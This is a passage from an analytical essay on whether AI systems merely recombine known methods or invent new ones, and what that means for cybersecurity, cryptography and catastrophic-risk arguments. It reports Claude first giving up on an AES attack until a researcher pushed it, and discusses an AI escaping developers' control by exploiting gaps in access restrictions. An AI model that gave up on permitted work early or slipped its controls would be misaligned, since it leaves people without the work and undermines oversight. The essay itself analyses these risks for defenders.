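The test takes years with human readers. Most mathematicians ignored Cayley's definition of a group for more than twenty years, and biologists largely overlooked Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on inheritance until 1900. Anyone who judged either idea after a decade would have been wrong. The chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof has been public for only two weeks, so it is too early to judge it this way.

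Adoption also depends on more than an idea's quality, because people prefer concepts that they can learn quickly and that come from colleagues they trust. An AI might form a concept that is too complicated for people but very useful to other AI systems, and a count of human papers would miss it. Four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's chess concepts, which suggests that at least some machine concepts can be taught to people. In formal mathematics, AI systems could shorten the wait by trying a new definition on thousands of theorems themselves.

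Even a clear success would show only that an AI had produced a new concept. It would not settle whether the concept came from recombining known ideas, as the mathematical concept of a group may have.

### Can the stronger claim be tested at all?

Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that anyone can systematically test for transformational creativity, and call the problem "potentially unsolvable". They accept that AI agents already produce valuable, novel and surprising results by combining and exploring. But they argue that the way current agents work prevents them from transforming a field.

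An agent picks each action by predicting a likely continuation of text, so it normally stays within the existing understanding of a subject. Its predetermined tools reflect that understanding too. Franceschelli and Musolesi recognise that newer agents can make their own tools, which in theory could let them change the rules. But a language model writes those tools, and the two researchers regard the model as a probabilistic picture of human language. They therefore think the new tools fill gaps in what the developers provided and don't take the agent beyond that existing understanding.

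The point about predetermined tools is weak, because what matters is whether the agent uses them to do something unprecedented. A programming language is a predetermined tool, yet an agent that has one can express any computation. Even the two instructions S and K are enough for that. Einstein's pencil and paper were also predetermined.

The argument about language models is better, because a system that assigns a very low probability to an unprecedented step may never try it. But Franceschelli and Musolesi make an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human habits, and developers now do a lot of this training. AlphaGo's move 37 shows what such training can do in a game. Franceschelli and Musolesi also treat making a tool as a single action, whereas Astra wrote a program, compared the program's predictions with the game, and added to the program. And a model isn't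 limited much by having to stay within what human language can express, since people stated relativity and every other transformation in human language.

They also assume that transforming a field requires at least one step that breaks its norms, but the history of hyperbolic geometry suggests otherwise. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri tried to prove Euclid's rule about parallel lines by a standard method: he assumed the rule was false and looked for a contradiction. He derived several theorems of the new geometry, then rejected them as absurd. About a century later, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky took such theorems seriously. Saccheri had already written down the rule-breaking assumption but lacked the judgement that it was worth keeping.

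One existing test trains a system on examples in some number of dimensions and asks it about a space with one more. Franceschelli and Musolesi reply that designing such tasks for every subject would itself take transformational creativity. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone can make a routine benchmark for such creativity, and ARC Prize will face this difficulty with its next version. But their claim that agents can't be transformationally creative could still be refuted if an AI produced one of the results they say would count, which include a new programming paradigm, an unprecedented artistic style and a novel non-Euclidean geometry.

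The claim that AI only recombines becomes empty as a prediction only if its defenders break every apparent counterexample down into familiar parts, as Simonton could do even for relativity. The claim would then be compatible with an AI that outperformed every scientist who has ever lived, so it would be no reason to expect superintelligence to arrive late or not at all. People might still use it to express a view about who deserves credit or what creativity is. Franceschelli and Musolesi discuss that separately as ontological creativity, which requires an agent to have its own motives and intentions.

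The opposite claim is hard to refute for a different reason. No number of failures can prove that AI will never form a new concept, because the next model might. Both sides can make their views testable by saying beforehand which result would change their minds and which ideas count as already known. Wyeth did the first in 2025, when he said that a proof of an open conjecture would count. AI has since met that standard many times. His more general standard, producing conceptual knowledge, still needs a test.

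| Test | Expected if AI only recombines | Expected if AI can form new concepts | Found by December 2026 | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar rules (ARC-AGI-3) | High scores, if it recombines well | High scores | 100% at best; 81.2% in the standard harness | Uses only familiar concepts; depends on the harness |
| Withheld knowledge | Failure, unless general relativity is itself a recombination | Success, given enough data | Small models have not derived the theory | Later knowledge leaks in; old texts are scarce |
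| Expert ratings of ideas | Novelty fades once experts check the sources | Novelty survives checking and execution | Older models' early lead disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas | Reviewers disagree and haven't read everything |
| Choosing between ideas (*TASTE*) | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | 60% at best; near or below chance in November | Treats experts' preferences as correct |
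| Tracing sources | Every idea has identifiable sources | Some ideas go beyond their sources | The origin of the enzyme finding remains in dispute | Records are private; any idea has parts |
| Later use | Few others adopt its ideas | Its concepts shorten other people's work | Too early to tell | Takes years; people may ignore useful ideas |

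## Would an AI that only recombined known methods be less dangerous?

The people who have to defend against an AI may need to know whether its methods are new, even if nobody can settle the question. If an AI could only combine methods that people already knew, everything it did would resemble something they had seen before. Security teams could then list the known methods of attack and prepare for each one, whereas an AI that invented methods could use one that nobody had listed.

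The defenders wouldn't have to anticipate every combination either. A thousand known methods form 10¹⁵ possible chains of five, but a chain fails if any one of its steps fails, so 1,000 defences, one for each method, could cover them all. Suppose the defenders catch each step nine times in ten, independently of the others. An attack with five steps would then get through once in 100,000 tries on average.

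An AI that used only known steps could still succeed about ten times if it made a million tries, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success. If it invented one step that the defenders never caught, its chance per try would rise to one in 10,000, and it would need only 100,000 tries to succeed about ten times. In this example, inventing one new method helps the attacker as much as making ten times as many attempts.

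An AI's breadth matters too, because few people know five fields well enough to combine their methods. In Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), more than 100 companies warn that organisations have only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They worry that AI makes sophisticated skills cheaper and more widely available, which can happen even if none of those skills are new.

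The calculation leaves out what defenders learn. Once they have caught a known method in one place, they can look for it everywhere, which lowers the attacker's chances on later tries. But a fast attacker can reach many targets before other defenders learn to look for the method, so the outcome depends heavily on which side moves faster.

### A surge of software flaws

Security researchers record publicly disclosed software flaws in a shared catalogue, the CVE list. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks searches using AI account for most of the surge.

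Most software flaws repeat mistakes that programmers have made for decades, so finding one rarely takes a new method. That makes the surge in discovered flaws a good test of what scale alone can do. So far, discoveries have far outnumbered attacks. VulnCheck says that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws and that this share has been stable. In October Microsoft published 1,415 advisories about flaws in its products, up from an average of about 100 a month before June, and attackers had exploited one of those flaws.

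A stable share of a doubled total still means twice as many exploited flaws, about 1,400 instead of 670. Other counts show smaller increases. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) compares a 105% rise in published flaws with a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used. Google, which counts more narrowly, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

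*Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers attribute the rise in attacks to faster use of high-risk flaws, "rather than a flood of new zero-days", which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. The researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI on flaws that are already disclosed. Known methods can do harm in these cases because the defenders knew about the flaw, and often had a fix for it, but hadn't installed it in time.

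Defenders have gained from AI as well. In July a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security team, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. If so, scale has a limit here, because a given set of methods can find only so many flaws in a given amount of code. A new method would remove that limit, since people would have to search all the old code again.

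### Weaknesses in cryptography

New methods ought to matter most in cryptography, because its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If a problem is hard enough, the known methods would still take too long to solve it even if they ran a million times faster.

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on two cryptographic schemes, including HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and Claude took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to weaken it. For a small version of the scheme, the expected computation needed for an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical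 to attack, and nobody uses HAWK yet.

Earlier researchers had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could attack it, but they hadn't established whether such a symmetry was feasible to find. Claude then found one. Defenders could have listed this attack among the known dangers, and experts would still have underestimated it because no one had managed to carry it out.

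The other scheme was AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Claude's attack works only on a reduced version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, and is far from practical even against that version. It builds on a long line of papers that all use a similar technique. Claude added a component that it called a Möbius Bridge, which made the best earlier attack 200 to 800 times faster. In Boden's terms this is closer to exploration than to transformation, though cryptographers might come to see the component as a new concept if it speeds up other attacks too.

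Claude nearly didn't look for it. In its first runs, it reported that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and later sent a few more messages insisting on original work. Claude had the main idea three days after the last of them. A few sentences of encouragement were enough to overcome its reluctance to try unlikely steps, so that reluctance won't reliably keep AI within familiar methods.

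The findings from later in the year are more serious and much harder to judge. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the findings don't affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers. On 2 December, the National Security Agency had said that the discoveries affect some systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

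Neither company is publishing its methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the models extended known techniques or introduced new ones. The two laboratories found weaknesses at around the same time, which might suggest that the discoveries followed from existing knowledge, but the companies haven't said whether the weaknesses were the same, and similar models could also produce the same new method.

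Defenders can act without knowing whether the models used new methods or recombined known ones. The government wants organisations to move quickly to the new standards, which rest on different mathematics, and switching protects them against the disclosed weaknesses in either case. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. The remaining risk is that the replacements have flaws too, and HAWK was itself a candidate to replace older schemes.

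### Expecting to lose without knowing how

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that we can predict the result of a contest with a stronger mind without being able to predict what it will do. In his chess example, an ordinary player facing Garry Kasparov couldn't have predicted all of Kasparov's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as he did. But the player could have been almost certain of losing.

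A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the available points, and one rated 800 points above can expect about 99%. The ratings come entirely from past results and contain no information about the moves played.

An AI limited to known methods would not necessarily be predictable. Garry Kasparov's opponents knew every legal move he could make, but they usually lost because they couldn't tell which sequence of moves would beat them. An AI that was much better than people at choosing among known methods could likewise surprise them constantly.

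The comparison with chess has limits. We can trust a chess rating because it rests on many games under fixed rules, but nobody has a comparable record of contests between AI systems and human institutions. Chess players also start with equal pieces, and even a world champion would probably lose to a decent club player after giving up a queen and both rooks. People can likewise put an AI at a disadvantage by restricting its access to money, computers and laboratories. These restrictions work even against moves that nobody has predicted, provided the AI can't get round them. New methods are most dangerous when they give the AI a way to do so.

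### A warning sign named in advance

Yudkowsky regarded the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that AI was approaching that kind of superiority. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that for three decades people had named this result as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". It mattered to Yudkowsky that they had named it beforehand. When AI solved earlier famous problems, one could ask whether it was only solving those that happened to be easy for a machine, but that doubt did not apply to a problem chosen in advance.

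He expected the methods behind the proof to also make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compared this to a company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. Nobody can make an efficient bomb from that uranium as it is, but the same process could enrich it further.

His argument doesn't depend on whether the proof contained a new concept. If recombination was enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it may also be enough for much of what people thought required new ideas, and an AI would need less novelty to become dangerous than they had assumed. Believing that Claude only connected known areas of mathematics is therefore no reason to find the proof less alarming.

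Williams suggests that Yudkowsky's reading could be totally wrong, because the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Wedding plans are harder to test than proofs, since a computer can check every line of a proof but nobody can run the same wedding a thousand times to compare plans.

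There is some evidence for this. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

But Yudkowsky had claimed only that the methods would extend to what people can test, so the two sides disagree less about mathematics than about how much danger lies in testable fields. Much of computer security is testable, because an attack usually either works or doesn't, but some attacks are harder to check than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can run the attack on HAWK to see whether it works, whereas the AES result is much harder to verify. Claude developed the AES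 attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. Persuading a government or running a secret project for years offers far less feedback than either attack.

In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Josh Snider (2026) agrees that AI will soon make similar leaps in AI research but doesn't think the proof should raise people's estimates of catastrophe. AI became superhuman at research before it could act widely in the world on its own, and Claude worked for long periods on the proof without anyone reporting that it broke into other systems to get the answer. Snider hopes that such an AI could help make later ones safe. One commenter replied that this is good news only if the problem of making them safe is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, and that it may be much harder or have no lasting solution. Good behavior on one project is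 also only slight evidence of how a stronger system would act when it had more to gain.

### Capability and power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people on both sides pay too much attention to cleverness. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades as people found uses for them and reorganised their work. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

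In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor replace "intelligence" with two concepts: capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. They argue that capability doesn't necessarily lead to power, because laws, organisations and the people who control resources can stop a capable system from gaining it. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that capability does lead to power. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, whether an AI invents methods or recombines them makes little difference to how dangerous it is, since neither automatically gives it power.

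They have refined this position as AI has improved. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced STABL, a research organisation that will study the bottlenecks. In medicine, one of their examples, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless people also find faster ways to test drugs.

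The software figures partly support them. AI helped double the number of recorded flaws, but by most counts the number that attackers exploited rose less. Something outside the model evidently limits how often the ability to find flaws leads to harm.

The weak point of this argument is that bottlenecks don't slow everyone equally. A drug company has to wait for regulatory approval, but a criminal doesn't. Hospitals have to test a software fix before they install it, and moving the world's computers to new cryptography takes years. Slow adoption delays defences as well as AI's benefits, which could give attackers a longer head start. Kapoor and colleagues seem aware of this, since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, to become central. An organisation that can keep working after an attack and recover quickly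 is better off whatever method the attacker used.

### What a list of known methods can test

One way to assess an AI system is to list the known dangerous methods and test whether it can carry out each one. If the system can only recombine known methods, the list covers all the parts it can combine, but the tests don't show how well it combines them. A model might pass 1,000 separate safety tests and then do harm with a chain of five harmless-looking steps. With 1,000 options for each step, there are 10¹⁵ such chains, too many to test. Assessors therefore also have to give the system whole tasks and measure how quickly, cheaply and often it succeeds.

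If a system can invent methods, a list of every method people know won't cover all the methods it might use. Assessors can do better by testing for outcomes. CryptanalysisBench, which Anthropic built with academics, gives models a collection of ciphers and measures whether they can find weaknesses. A model gets credit for a successful attack whether its method is known or new. But assessors have to think of the outcome to test, and a model's failure is convincing only if they tried hard enough to get it to succeed. Assessors who had stopped after Claude's first runs on AES would have concluded that it couldn't improve on human work.

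Common accounts of how AI might cause great harm depend on new methods to very different degrees:

| Threat | Does it need new methods? | How much would a list of known methods help? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers exploit disclosed software flaws faster and more widely | No | A lot, if defenders can install fixes quickly enough |
| Unskilled people carry out attacks that used to need experts | No | A lot, if tests measure how much the AI helps a beginner |
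| An AI breaks widely used cryptography | Perhaps; the attack on HAWK followed a known route | Partly, because experts may underestimate a listed danger |
| AI speeds up its own development | Only if an essential idea is missing | Partly, because the speed matters more than the method |
| An AI escapes its developers' control | Not if the controls have known gaps | It would find those gaps but no others |
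| An AI builds weapons using principles that people don't know | Yes | Hardly at all |

The last row includes the most extreme scenarios. In one thought experiment, which LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. That would take engineering far beyond anything people know how to do, but the proof that Claude helped find required no such engineering.

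Someone who is confident that AI can only recombine known methods has reason to worry less about the last row of the table, but not about the first two. Limits on access help with most of the table, because they reduce what a system can do by any method. In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to restrict the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. Such restrictions give people time to fix what the testers find, but they don't protect anyone against a similar model from a developer who imposes no restrictions.
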